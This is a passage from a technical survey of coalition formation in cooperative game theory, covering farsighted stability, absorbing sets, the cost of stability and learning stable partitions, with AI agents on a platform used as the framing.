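| β | however the others regroup, if the group can fit its plan to their response | yes |
| γ | when every coalition that loses members breaks up into single agents | yes |
| δ | when the remaining members of each such coalition stay together | no |

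If groups do not affect outsiders, all four versions are the same as core stability. The three roommates with circular preferences therefore have no stable partition under any version, so none of the four guarantees that one exists.

With externalities, the versions of stability differ in how hard it is to leave. Every γ-stable or δ-stable partition is β-stable, and every β-stable partition is α-stable. When mergers benefit outsiders, the worst response for a departing group is for all the others to split up. The group can plan for that response in advance, so α-stability and β-stability coincide. Every δ-stable partition is also γ-stable in these games, because a departing group does better when the agents it has left stay together. If mergers harm outsiders, every γ-stable partition is δ-stable.

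Abe proves that with three or more sellers who share equally, the grand coalition is always α-, β- and γ-stable, but no partition is δ-stable. With three sellers, the δ assumption leads to a cycle. One seller leaves the grand coalition to get 0.111, the remaining two split up because each gets 0.0625 alone but only 0.056 as a pair, and the three lone sellers then reunite to get 0.083 each.

A four-agent game in Abe's paper has neither a γ-stable nor a δ-stable partition, although mergers benefit outsiders in it too:

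| Partition | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All four together | 1 each |
| Three together, one alone | 2 each, 7 alone |
| Two pairs | 5 each |
| One pair, two alone | 3 each in the pair, 6 each alone |
| All four alone | 4 each |

Four agents get 4 each alone and 5 each in two pairs, so they would all gain by pairing up. But a member of either pair could then get 6 by leaving. The other pair would then separate, because its members would get 3 each together and 4 each apart. An agent would also gain by leaving a group of three or four, whether or not the others stayed together. The two pairs are nevertheless α- and β-stable. If one agent left, the others could all separate, which would reduce its payoff to 4.

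Partitions with low total payoffs can also be stable under the α and β versions. With five sellers, a trio and a pair are stable even though they earn 0.222 in total and all five together would earn 0.25. Each member of the trio gets 0.037 and would get 0.05 in the grand coalition, but each member of the pair already gets 0.056 and has no reason to join.

The grand coalition is stable in all four senses if no merger makes any member of the merging coalitions worse off. Under this condition, starting from any partition, an agent's payoff never falls as the other coalitions merge into its own one at a time, so no agent does better in any other partition than in the grand coalition. The three sellers violate this condition because two lone sellers lose by forming a pair.

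### Looking several moves ahead

In *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, Bloch (1996) objects that all four versions assume how the others will respond without explaining why they would choose that response. In the δ version, for example, a seller who leaves assumes that the other two will stay together, although each of them would gain by separating. A seller who looks ahead expects them to separate, so it stays and earns 0.083 rather than leaving and earning 0.0625.

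Ray and Vohra point out that this reasoning holds however the remaining pair divides its 0.111, because one member gets at most 0.056 and would do better alone. A seller who leaves can therefore expect only 0.0625, so the grand coalition is stable if it gives each seller at least that much.

In 1974, John Harsanyi raised a related problem with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, in which an objection does not count if another coalition would overturn its result. He argued that a coalition might make such an objection because it wants what would follow. Under the definition of domination that grew out of his work, one partition farsightedly dominates another if a chain of moves leads from the second to the first and every coalition that moves prefers the final partition to the one it moves from, whatever its payoffs in between.

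A farsighted stable set is a set of partitions in which none farsightedly dominates another, and every partition outside the set is farsightedly dominated by one inside. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (Chwe, 1994) proposed a more permissive solution, the largest consistent set. A partition belongs to this set if any group that leaves might end up in a partition, also in the set, that is no better for its members. To find the set, one starts with all partitions and repeatedly removes any that some group could leave and be sure of gaining, whichever remaining partition its move led to. The process ends when no more partitions can be removed.

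*Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* (2010) shows that, for the three sellers, the largest consistent set contains only the grand coalition. If one seller leaves, the other two may separate and all three may then reunite, which gives the seller who left the same 0.083 as before. A member of a pair, however, gains by leaving, because it gets 0.0625 if all three stay alone and 0.083 if they reunite, both more than its current 0.056.

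### Foresight in hedonic games

*Farsighted stability in hedonic games* (Diamantoudi and Xue, 2003) shows that when groups do not affect outsiders and no agent is indifferent between two coalitions, every core-stable partition is also farsightedly stable. A similar result holds for Nash stability, but not for individual or contractual individual stability.

Each core-stable partition forms a farsighted stable set by itself, because agents can reach it from any other partition through moves that farsighted agents would make. In every coalition that does not belong to the core-stable partition, at least one member prefers its coalition in the core-stable partition, since otherwise the first coalition would block that partition. This member can leave and be alone for now. The same argument applies to the agents it leaves behind, so departures can continue until every agent is either alone or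 in its final coalition. The lone agents can then form the missing coalitions. Every agent that moves prefers the final partition to the one it moves from.

Farsighted agents can therefore escape some cycles that trap short-sighted ones. In the earlier roommate example, all three agents rank the room for three second. That arrangement is core-stable, but when a and b share a room, successive blocking coalitions never lead to it. Agent b prefers the room for three to living with a. If b looks ahead, it can leave a and accept being alone for a while, because all three agents would then be alone and would agree to share.

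Foresight does not produce stability for the roommates who rank the room for three last. One agent in each pair has its first choice and will not move, so each of the three partitions with a pair is farsightedly dominated by exactly one of the others, in a cycle. A set containing only one of these partitions leaves another undominated, while any two of them include one that dominates the other. In *Supplement to “The Farsighted Stable Set”*, Ray and Vohra (2015) use a version of this game to show that a farsighted stable set need not exist. They also report Diamantoudi and Xue's result that in games with strict preferences and the top-coalition property, the only core-stable partition is also the only farsighted stable set.

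The largest consistent set does exist for these roommates, but it contains all three partitions with a pair. If b leaves a for c, a may then pair with c, leaving b alone. That possibility deters b from leaving. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so the set does not predict who will share a room.

Agents that look ahead may also stay in a partition even when another would give all of them more. In a four-agent example from *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents*, each agent gets 5 if they form two pairs and 6 if all four form the grand coalition. The pairs may still refuse to merge, because one agent could later leave the grand coalition to get 8, leaving the other three with 4 each.

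### Refining farsighted stability

In games with payments, a farsighted agent also needs to know how each coalition's departure affects everyone else's payoffs. Harsanyi's definition lets the coalition that moves set those payoffs, even for outsiders. *The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) argues that this gives the moving coalition far too much power, and requires the payoffs of untouched coalitions to stay the same.

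Ray and Vohra's definition can reverse the conclusion reached under Harsanyi's. Suppose there are three agents, and one alone earns 0, any pair earns 3, and all three together earn 6. If each takes 2, every pair has 4 and would earn only 3 by leaving. Under Harsanyi's definition, this division cannot belong to a stable set. Under Ray and Vohra's, it forms a farsighted stable set by itself, as does any other division that gives every agent more than 0 and every pair more than 3.

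Lucas's ten-player game also has a farsighted stable set, although it has no von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set. One such farsighted set contains only the division that gives each odd-numbered player 0.9 and each even-numbered player 0.1. In 2015, Ray and Vohra still did not know whether every transferable-utility game has a farsighted stable set. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007) proves that the largest consistent set is never empty in these games.

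Another difficulty is that farsighted domination requires agents to gain from their moves, but not to choose their best ones. Vohra and Ray (2018), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, give an example with two agents who start with 1 each. Agent 1 can end this arrangement, leaving both with 0 until agent 2 moves. Agent 2 can then give each of them 10, or take 20 and leave agent 1 with nothing. The path to 10 each counts as a farsighted objection to the starting point, because both agents gain from their moves. But agent 2 would rather take 20, so agent 1 should not move.

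Vohra and Ray therefore add the requirement that, at every step, no coalition could do better by making a different move. They prove that a farsighted stable set in a coalitional game meets this requirement if it has two properties that are easy to check. Any farsighted stable set with only one combination of payoffs has both properties, so the equal division above meets the requirement.

### Proposals in sequence

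Bloch specifies who can act and when, rather than assuming how agents will respond. One agent proposes a coalition that includes itself, and the other members answer in a fixed order. If all accept, the coalition forms and its members leave the game. Otherwise, the first agent to refuse makes the next proposal. Agreements are binding, so members cannot later leave a coalition or admit anyone else. Each coalition divides its earnings by a fixed rule.

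When all agents are alike, Bloch shows that under a condition that holds for sellers, the agents in effect choose the sizes of their coalitions one after another. The first of three sellers has three options:

- If it stays alone, the other two will also choose to be alone, and it gets 0.0625.
- If it forms a pair, it gets 0.056.
- If it proposes the grand coalition, it gets 0.083.

It therefore proposes the grand coalition, and the others accept.

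With six sellers, the first one does better by staying out. If the other five form a cartel, they get 0.0222 each. If another seller also stayed out, the remaining four would not find a cartel worthwhile, and all six would end up alone with 0.0204. The five therefore stay together, and the first seller gets 0.111, compared with 0.042 in a cartel of six. The sellers earn 0.222 in total, although all six together could earn 0.25. (Buyers, who are not agents in this game, benefit from the lower price.)

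Ray and Vohra's 1999 model also lets agents bargain over how to divide what a coalition earns. Since these earnings depend on which other coalitions form later, a proposal must specify a division for every partition that could still result. Each refusal reduces the value of any later agreement. For n sellers, Ray and Vohra prove that L of them stay out and the rest form one cartel, where L is the smallest whole number for which n − L < (L + 2)² + 1. All the sellers join the cartel only when there are four or fewer. If each refusal reduces the value of later agreements only slightly, the cartel's members divide its profit almost equally, even though the model does not assume equal sharing.

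A public good can lead to inefficiency with only three agents. In Ray and Vohra's example, each agent gets 1 if all three provide the good together. If one leaves, it gets 2 by using what the other two provide, and they get 0.25 each. They would get nothing if they separated, so unlike the pair of sellers, they stay together. An agent can therefore count on getting 2 by leaving, and the grand coalition cannot give that much to all three. The likely result is that one agent leaves and the total is 2.5 instead of 3.

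This result depends on agreements being final. After one agent leaves, the other two could offer it 2.1 to return and keep 0.45 each, and all three would gain. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that the outcome should be efficient if agents can renegotiate any agreement. But the agent that left has a strong bargaining position only while it stays out, and once it returns, another agent could threaten to leave. Ray and Vohra leave this problem unsolved.

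Binding proposals do not remove the roommates' problem either. Bloch studies agents with the same circular preferences who follow stationary strategies, meaning that their response to an offer does not depend on how often they have heard it before. Suppose that a and b form a pair. Since b would rather be with c, b must expect c to refuse. But c would refuse only if a were willing to pair with c, and a has no reason to do so because b always accepts a's offer. No stationary equilibrium exists, since under any set of such strategies some agent would gain by changing its own. In Ray and Vohra's model, such an equilibrium does exist when agents can bargain freely over payments, although they may have to choose at random whom to approach.

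### How much the predictions assume

Farsighted agents must know and infer a lot. With six sellers, the first must foresee that the other five will stay together, by working out that a second departure would make the cartel collapse. It must also know what every seller would earn in each partition, and trust the others to make the same calculation. If it expects the other five to separate, it should join the cartel, because it would earn 0.042 there and only 0.0204 if all six acted alone.

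More permissive solutions can exist where stricter ones don't, but they rule out fewer partitions. *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* proposes a weaker kind of stable set that always exists. For the three sellers, one such set contains only the grand coalition and another contains the other four partitions, so together they rule out none of the five.

Models with a fixed order of proposals give sharper predictions, but Vohra and Ray describe those predictions as "notoriously sensitive" to the rules of the negotiation. Ray and Vohra illustrate this with a game without externalities. Agents 1 and 2 earn 3 as a pair, all three agents earn 4 together, and every other coalition earns nothing. If agent 1 or 2 proposes first, the two form a pair, take about 1.5 each and leave agent 3 with nothing. If agent 3 proposes first, it offers each of the others about 1.5, keeps about 1, and all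 three work together.

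## What can be expected, or done, when no partition is stable?

When no partition is stable, the agents are still in some partition at every moment. To predict which one, we take the agents' options as given. A designer, such as the operator of a platform where AI agents find partners, can also change those options, for example by paying agents to stay or charging them to leave.

### Partitions that agents never leave

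Suppose blocking coalitions form one at a time, and each agent they abandon is then alone. An absorbing set is a set of partitions in which a series of blocking coalitions can lead from any partition to any other, but none leads out of the set. A stable partition is an absorbing set by itself. Shenoy studied the same idea in 1979 under the name "elementary dynamic solution".

Every game has an absorbing set. To see why, put two partitions in the same class if agents can move from either one to the other. Agents who leave a class can never return to it, and there are only finitely many classes, so they must eventually reach one they cannot leave.

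For the three roommates who rank the room for three last, the absorbing set consists of the three partitions with a pair. From this we can predict that two of the roommates will always be sharing a room, but not which two.

Absorbing sets narrow down the outcome more in some games than in others. *The Stability of the Roommate Problem Revisited* (Iñarra, Larrea and Molis, 2007) adds three agents to the roommate example: two who are each other's first choice and one who prefers to be alone. The absorbing set still has three partitions, and the new agents are in the same groups in all of them. In a six-agent game by Bonifacio and colleagues, agents 1, 2 and 3 have circular preferences over one another, and so do 4, 5 and 6. But agent 3 likes agent 4 best, and 4 accepts 3 whenever 5 and 6 pair up. The absorbing set contains 14 of the 20 partitions that the agents can form from groups they find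 acceptable, and we can predict from it only that two of agents 4, 5 and 6 will be together.

When a game has several absorbing sets, the first move can decide which one the agents reach. For the roommates who rank the room for three second, one absorbing set is the room for three, which is stable, and the other is the cycle of pairs. If they start alone and each of the four possible groups is equally likely to form first, they have a one-in-four chance of reaching the stable partition. Agents who can form only pairs cannot get permanently stuck in a cycle if a stable matching exists. Diamantoudi, Miyagawa and Xue proved in 2004 that blocking pairs can then lead to a stable matching from any starting point.

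### Odd circles

When agents can only form pairs, a stable matching exists unless Tan's arrangement of the agents contains an odd circle of three or more. The arrangement is stable, meaning that no two agents would both prefer each other to what they have now, where an agent in a circle counts as having only its less preferred neighbour. If the members of a circle of five pair up, one is left over, and one of its neighbours will leave its own partner to join it.

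Most large random games have at least one odd circle, but few of their agents belong to one. Glitzner and Manlove (2025), in *Perspectives on Unsolvability in the Roommates Problem*, report an estimate by Mertens that, in random games with no stable matching, the number of agents in odd circles grows slightly more slowly than the square root of the total number of agents, so a game with 100 times as many agents would have less than ten times as many in odd circles. Under other preferences, all agents can belong to a single odd circle. This happens when the number of agents is odd and each agent's first choice ranks it last, its second choice ranks it second to last, and so on.

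An odd circle can also break up pairs outside it. In a ten-agent example by Iñarra and colleagues, agents 1, 2 and 3 form a circle, agent 10 prefers to be alone, and the others are in the pairs 4–7, 5–8 and 6–9. While agent 1 is alone, agent 7 leaves 4 for 1. What follows depends on whom agent 4 turns to:

- If 4 takes 8 from 5, then 5 can take 9 from 6, and 6 can take 7 from 1.
- If 4 takes 9 from 6, then 6 can take 8 from 5, and 5 can take 7 from 1.

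In both cases the new pairs are permanent, while agents 1, 2 and 3 keep changing partners. *Absorbing sets in roommate problems* (Inarra, Larrea and Molis, 2013) shows more generally that any two absorbing sets of a roommate problem differ only in how they pair the agents who have no reason to move.

### How long each pair lasts

An absorbing set does not show how much time agents spend in each partition. *Stochastic Stability for Roommate Markets* (Klaus, Klijn and Walzl, 2008) assumes that two agents meet at random in each period and pair up if both would gain. When roommates a and b are together, only a meeting between b and c changes the partition. If all pairs meet equally often, each agent is alone a third of the time. If b and c meet half as often as the other pairs, a and b stay together twice as long as any other pair, and c is alone half the time. Whoever arranges the meetings can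 therefore influence who spends the most time alone, without changing anyone's preferences.

Klaus and colleagues also let agents pair up by mistake with a small probability. As this probability approaches zero, the matchings that remain likely in the long run are exactly those in the absorbing sets, so allowing rare mistakes does not make the prediction more precise. They give examples showing why the result does not extend easily to larger groups. The model also assumes that agents are short-sighted, so b leaves a for c even though c will then leave b for a.

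### Excluding an agent

If a designer excludes one member of each odd circle, the remaining agents have a stable matching. Glitzner and Manlove point out that this could leave up to a third of the agents without a partner, the maximum occurring when all of them are in circles of three. The whole loss falls on the excluded agents' principals. If one of these principals insists on including its agent, a neighbour in the circle will again want to leave its partner for that agent.

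A designer who cannot exclude anyone might choose the matching with the fewest blocking pairs, but Biró, Inarra and Molis find in *A new solution for the roommate problem* (2014) that this aim is incompatible with keeping as many agents as possible in pairs that are stable among themselves.

### Accepting a small shortfall

In games with payments, a designer can choose a division in the least core, which minimizes the largest underpayment, ε, to any coalition.

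In the three-agent majority game, each pair must then receive at least 1 − ε. Adding these three conditions gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − ε), so ε must be at least 1/3. Equal shares achieve this minimum, since each pair gets 2/3, which is 1/3 less than it could earn. For A, B and C, the same sum gives 20 ≥ 21 − 3ε. The smallest ε is again 1/3, but now out of a total of 10, and the least core gives A 4⅓, B 3⅓ and C 2⅓. In Maschler's lunch game, where each pair can earn 8 and all three players together earn 9, the smallest ε is 2.

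This remedy requires no payments, but each pair gives up a gain of ε. The division lasts only if something keeps pairs from leaving, such as a negotiating cost of at least ε for any coalition that leaves. One principal that refuses to accept the shortfall can do little, because a lone agent earns nothing in these games, but if two refuse, their agents can leave together and share the gain.

### Paying agents to stay

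An outside party can instead offer the agents a payment that they receive only if they all stay in the grand coalition. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest such payment that gives the grand coalition a stable division.

Suppose n equal agents earn 1 if at least k of them cooperate. Paying each agent 1/k is enough for stability, because any k agents then already receive the 1 they could earn by leaving. The payments total n/k, so the subsidy is n/k − 1. In the three-agent majority game, the subsidy is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5, and each agent gets ½. With 101 agents and a majority of 51, the subsidy is about 0.98, almost as much as the agents earn together.

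The subsidy can be larger than the earnings when a group's value depends on who is in it. Suppose seven agents have seven winning trios, each agent belongs to three of them, and any two trios share exactly one agent. Every trio must receive 1, and the cheapest way to do this is to pay each agent 1/3. The payments total 7/3 but the agents earn only 1, so the subsidy is 4/3. A similar game with 57 agents needs a subsidy of 6.125. Bachrach and colleagues prove that a subsidy of (√n − 1) × v(N) is always enough if separate coalitions never lose value by merging. Calculating the exact subsidy can be hard even for weighted voting games, but they give a fast method for approximating it as closely as desired.

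The cost also depends on which partition the designer wants. Keeping A, B and C together costs only 0.5, but keeping A and B together without C costs 2.5, because the three agents still need 10.5 in total and the pair earns only 8. A takes 4.5 of that 8 and B takes 3.5. The whole 2.5 goes to C, which would otherwise try to win over A or B.

If C's principal rejects the subsidised grand coalition, C loses its 2.5 and earns nothing alone. The others lose the subsidy too, but they can still earn 8 as a pair, the same total they received in the subsidised coalition. So no principal can gain by refusing. If the outside party stops paying the subsidy, though, the core is empty again.

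### Charging agents to leave

When a fixed rule divides the earnings, a designer can make moving expensive. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) describes a version in which every member of a departing coalition loses a fixed amount. In the unequal-sharing version of the running example, each partition becomes stable once the charge per member of a new coalition reaches the following level:

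| Partition | Charge needed | The gain it has to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 0.17 | A's gain from leaving with B (3⅓ to 3.5) |
| AB, with C alone | 0.5 | A's gain from switching to C (3.5 to 4) |
| AC, with B alone | 0.5 | C's gain from switching to B (3 to 3.5) |
| BC, with A alone | 2 | B's gain from switching to A (2.5 to 4.5) |
| A, B and C each alone | 3.5 | A's gain from joining B (0 to 3.5) |

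No partition is stable if the charge is below 0.17. *Efficiency and Stability in a Process of Teams Formation* (2021) has a similar result for a model of project teams: very small switching costs leave the predictions unchanged, while sufficiently high ones always produce a stable state. Here, the most productive partition needs the smallest charge to be stable, but agents who have already paired up will not move to it, because whichever pair has formed, one of its members would lose by admitting the third agent. High charges can also preserve bad partitions. If the charge is above 3.5, agents who start alone stay alone and earn nothing.

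Suppose the charge is 0.6 and A is with B. Nobody ever pays the charge, but it harms C, which earns nothing and can no longer attract A. If A's principal refuses the charge and the other two accept it, A moves to C and gets 4 instead of 3.5. C then stays with A because switching to B would gain it only 0.5, less than the charge. A's principal therefore benefits from refusing, but if C's principal also refuses, the cycle resumes. A platform would therefore have to make the charge a condition of entry for everyone.

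### Counting only some objections

Some blocking coalitions may never form because their members gain too little or because too many agents would have to coordinate. In the six-agent game with symmetric values, only {3,4,5} blocks the partition {1,2,3}, {5,6}, {4}. Agent 3's payoff would rise by about 11%, from 9 to 10. The partition is therefore stable if agents move only for gains of more than 12%, or if at most two agents can coordinate to deviate.

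Demeulemeester and Peters (2024) show in *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games* that if no group of up to q agents blocks a partition, there is a limit on the factor by which a larger group could improve all its members' payoffs. They find that this factor is sometimes smaller for larger groups.

Such a limit arises, for example, in the game of mutual friendship, where each agent's payoff is the fraction of its group who are its friends. Suppose that no pair blocks a partition but a larger group does. That group must contain two friends. They could get ½ each as a pair, and since no pair blocks, at least one of them already gets ½ or more. No group can give that agent as much as 1, because agents do not count as their own friends. Its payoff in the larger group would therefore be less than double its current one.

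*ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games* counts blocking coalitions instead, and accepts a partition if at most a fraction ε of all possible coalitions block it. In the six-agent example, the fraction is one in 63. That is reassuring if agents try out groups at random, but less so if agents 3, 4 and 5 can work out that they would be better off together.

These definitions do not stop anyone from leaving. The agents whose objections do not count miss out on a gain. A platform could enforce a size limit by allowing only two agents at a time to negotiate in private. Agents 3, 4 and 5 could still leave if all three of their principals used another channel, but any one of them could prevent this by declining.

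### Working for two groups at once

If agents can divide their effort between coalitions, a stable solution always exists. Each coalition S gets a weight w(S) from 0 to 1, the fraction of full strength at which it works. The weights of each agent's coalitions add up to at most 1. The solution is stable if every possible coalition S has a member that spends all its effort in coalitions it ranks at least as high as S. That member has no spare effort for S and no reason to shift any to it.

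Ron Aharoni and Tamás Fleiner used Scarf's lemma to prove that such a solution always exists, as *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs* (2024) explains. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (2009) shows that finding one is PPAD-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method. For games with only pairs, Tan's arrangement is such a solution and can be found quickly. In it, members of an odd circle work at half strength with each neighbour.

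For the three roommates, each pair gets a weight of ½. Agent a would like more of b's time, but b spends the rest of it with c, whom b prefers. The same is true of the other two agents. If output is proportional to effort, the unequal shares of A, B and C give A (3.5 + 4)/2 = 3.75, B 3.5 and C 3.25. The total of 10.5 is more than any partition earns.

Taking turns does not achieve this. Three pairs at half strength do as much work as one and a half pairs at full strength, but three agents can form only one pair if each can be in only one group at a time. If each pair works a third of the time, A gets 2.5, B 2.33 and C 2.17, for a total of 7. Any two would do better by pairing permanently. Even if they meant to keep to the schedule, A and C would both gain by working together during A and B's turn.

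Dividing effort has a drawback for every agent, because each spends half its time with its second choice. Switching between tasks may also reduce output. If C's principal insists that C work full-time with one partner or not at all, no stable solution remains, because C would leave A for B, B would leave C for A, and A would leave B for C. If C withdraws from the game, A and B can stay together.

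A designer could also increase an agent's capacity. *Near-Feasible Solutions to Complex Stable Matching Problems* (2025) looks for small changes in capacity that make a stable matching possible. If C could work at full strength with both A and B, perhaps because its principal paid for a second copy, those two pairs would be stable. A would have its favourite partner, so it would not leave for B. C's principal would receive 6.5 from the two pairs, before paying for the copy.

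## What if agents do not know what each coalition is worth?

So far, we have assumed that agents know what every coalition would earn, or at least how they would rank the coalitions they could join. AI agents that serve different principals often lack this knowledge. They may not know how capable their potential partners are, or what the other principals want and therefore which offers those principals would accept. Even if agents have all the facts, working out what a coalition could achieve may take more effort than the answer is worth.

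### Beliefs about ability

Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier introduced the Bayesian core in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (2004). It replaces the value of each coalition with what each agent expects that value to be. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2010), in *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty*, give the example of a good carpenter who can work with either of two electricians, 2 and 3. An ambitious project pays 1,000 if it succeeds and a moderate one pays 500. The chance of success depends on the electrician's ability, which the carpenter can only guess:

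| Electrician's ability | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds | Carpenter's belief about 2 | Carpenter's belief about 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Bad | 10% | 70% | 30% | 20% |

The carpenter expects an ambitious project with electrician 3 to earn 540 and a moderate one 415. With electrician 2, the carpenter expects 430 and 400. Suppose that partners share equally and that no other coalition earns anything. Either electrician would then join the carpenter, whose expected share of an ambitious project is 270 with electrician 3 and 215 with electrician 2. The only stable partition therefore pairs the carpenter with electrician 3.

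Now suppose they try the ambitious project and it fails. By Bayes' rule, the carpenter should lower the probability that 3 is good from 50% to 22% and raise the probability that 3 is bad from 20% to 39%. The best project with 3 is now the moderate one, with expected earnings of 391. That is less than 430, so the only stable partition pairs the carpenter with 2. The stable partition has changed even though nobody's ability has, and even a good electrician fails at one ambitious project in five.

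In the general definition, an agreement specifies a partition, a project for each coalition and each member's percentage of its coalition's earnings. The agreement must include the project because members with different beliefs may disagree about which one is best. An agreement is in the weak Bayesian core if no coalition has an alternative under which every member expects, given its own beliefs, to be better off. It is in the strong Bayesian core if no agent believes it could propose a coalition that would make itself better off and no other member worse off.

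Either core can be empty. Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier (2007), in *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, give a sufficient condition for a Bayesian core to exist and a way to test whether small games have one. *Coalitional game with opinion exchange* (2017) finds that one version of the core is likely to be empty when there are many agents, but that exchanging opinions can make it non-empty under certain conditions.

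The timing of agents' commitments also matters. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) describes a model by Ieong and Shoham in which agents sign a contract before they learn the true values. Suppose that A, B and C always earn 10 together, that A and B earn either 12 or 4 as a pair, with equal probability, and that all other coalitions earn nothing. Before they learn the values, A and B are satisfied with a contract that gives them 4.5 each, because they expect to earn only 8 as a pair. If they then learn that they could earn 12, they will leave unless the contract binds them.

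### Learning by working together

After switching to electrician 2, the carpenter may never find out how good electrician 3 is. If an ambitious project with 2 succeeds, the expected earnings from another such project rise to 602, and the carpenter has no immediate reason to try 3 again. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier therefore let agents value a partnership partly for what they would learn from it.

In simulations testing this, ten agents formed software companies over 500 rounds. The agents knew one another's roles but not how good each was, and they learned only from the results of their own company. With later earnings counted for less, agents that took the value of information into account earned about 75% as much as fully informed agents. They did about as well when their initial beliefs were misleading, even though 82 of the 90 beliefs they held about one another still gave a probability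 of at least 50% to the wrong level of ability at the end. The agents had learned enough to choose good partners without learning much about everyone else.

In a version with five agents, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also placed some agents in a partition that was stable under the agents' initial beliefs and kept them there. These agents earned substantially less than those that kept learning and regrouping. A partition can be stable merely because the agents do not know about better alternatives.

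### Stability from records of past coalitions

A platform might have records of what past coalitions earned but no model of its agents' abilities. In *Learning Cooperative Games*, Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015) show that such records are enough to find a division of payoffs that is probably approximately stable. They assume an unknown random process generates the recorded coalitions. Their method finds the division with the smallest total payoff that gives every recorded coalition at least what it earned, and ignores all other coalitions.

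The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. With enough records, the method has at least a 1 − δ probability of finding a good division. A division is good if the next coalition from the same random process has less than an ε chance of being able to earn more than its members receive. The number of records needed is far smaller than the number of possible coalitions, because a division among n agents is only n numbers and is unlikely to fit a large random sample by accident.

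This works for every transferable-utility game, even one with an empty core. The method imposes only some of the core's conditions, so it never distributes more than it would take to satisfy every coalition.

Payoffs can look stable only because a coalition is missing from the records. In the running example, suppose the platform has often seen A with B, A with C and all three together, but never B with C. The platform could give A 8 and the others 1 each. A and B then receive 9 together, as do A and C, so no recorded coalition could do better. But B and C receive only 2 together and could earn 6 as a pair. Balcan and colleagues assume that past coalitions are a good guide to future ones, which fails if agents seek out partners who look attractive given their current payoffs.

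### When records are not enough

Without payments, the platform has to find a partition that probably has no blocking coalition, or report correctly that no core-stable partition exists. Sliwinski and Zick (2017), in *Learning Hedonic Games*, found that this is possible for some kinds of preference but not for others, and Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023), in *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games*, added several more. The records now contain each member's value for the coalition, and "yes" means that a fast method works with a reasonable number of records:

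| What agents care about in a coalition | Can the platform learn their preferences? | Can it learn a stable partition? |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of their values for the members | yes | no |
| The average of those values | yes | no |
| The worst member | yes | no |
| Size only | yes | no |
| The best member, then small size | yes | yes |
| Their favourite subset of its members, then small size | no | yes |
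| The subsets they most want to avoid, then large size | no | yes |
| Friends first, or avoiding enemies first | yes | yes |

Some of these results need extra information. For example, when agents care about a coalition's best member or a favourite subset, the recorded values must show whether two coalitions differ in that member or subset, or only in size.

The platform learns preferences accurately only for coalitions like those in the records, but a stable partition may need other coalitions, so learning preferences is not enough. Sliwinski and Zick prove this for additive values with the earlier example of five agents at a round table, who all like both their neighbours. Suppose the records contain only pairs of neighbours. If agents value non-neighbours at −4, no partition is stable, because at least one of the five recorded pairs blocks each possible partition. If they value non-neighbours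 at 0 or more, the grand coalition is stable. The records are the same in both cases, so no answer is right in both.

The problem can also arise when a stable partition is certain to exist. Sliwinski and Zick give an example in which agents judge a coalition by its worst member and the records fit two different games. Each game has a stable partition, but whichever partition the agents choose, some recorded coalition would break away in at least one of the games.

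*Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions* (2018) extends the approach to agents who can work together only if a communication network connects them. The network can help, because a fast method exists when it has no cycles. More generally, Jha and Zick prove in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) that the number of records needed grows only in proportion to the number of agents. The hard part is finding a partition that none of the recorded coalitions blocks.

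Fioravanti and colleagues assume that no coalition is more than a fixed number of times as likely to appear in the records as any other. This makes it possible to learn a stable partition for agents who judge a coalition by its worst member, but not for classes of games in which finding an exactly stable partition takes far too long, so records that leave out important coalitions are not the only obstacle. The assumption also makes the guarantee less useful. If there are thirty agents and every coalition is equally likely, a given pair appears about once in a billion draws, so a partition can meet the guarantee even though many pairs would leave it.

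### The cost of working out a joint plan

Two delivery firms that merge their fleets save money only if they can find better routes. Finding the best routes is NP-complete and impractical for large fleets. Larson and Sandholm therefore note in *Anytime coalition structure generation* that a coalition's value can mean either what it would earn with the best plan or what it can earn when computation is limited or costly.

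Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Coalition Formation Among Bounded Rational Agents*, adopt the second meaning. Their agents weigh the quality of a plan against the cost of computing it. The longer version, *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents* (1997), shows that both the best partition and its stability depend on this cost and on how quickly the agents' algorithms improve a plan. Sandholm and Lesser also ran experiments with vehicle-routing data from five dispatch centres.

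In the example with A, B and C, suppose that a joint plan costs 1 to compute, whether it is for two agents or three. The pairs then earn 7, 6 and 5, and the grand coalition earns 9. If A gets 4, B gets 3 and C gets 2, each pair receives exactly what it could earn on its own, so the core is no longer empty. The cost helps because the three half-time pairs that made the core empty need one and a half plans in total, while the grand coalition needs only one.

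If the cost of computing falls to 0.5, the agents become more productive but have no stable way to divide their earnings. Satisfying every pair would take a total of 9.75, and the grand coalition earns only 9.5, so the core is empty again.

Planning for three agents may also be much harder than planning for two. If a plan for three costs 4 while a plan for a pair still costs 1, the grand coalition earns only 6. A and B can earn 7 without C, so leaving C out is now best. The core is still empty, because giving every pair at least what it can earn on its own would take 9.

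### Why agents may misreport

A platform that does not know what agents can do or what their principals want could ask the agents, but Chalkiadakis and Boutilier warn that agents usually have an incentive to exaggerate their abilities unless a contract or mechanism prevents it.

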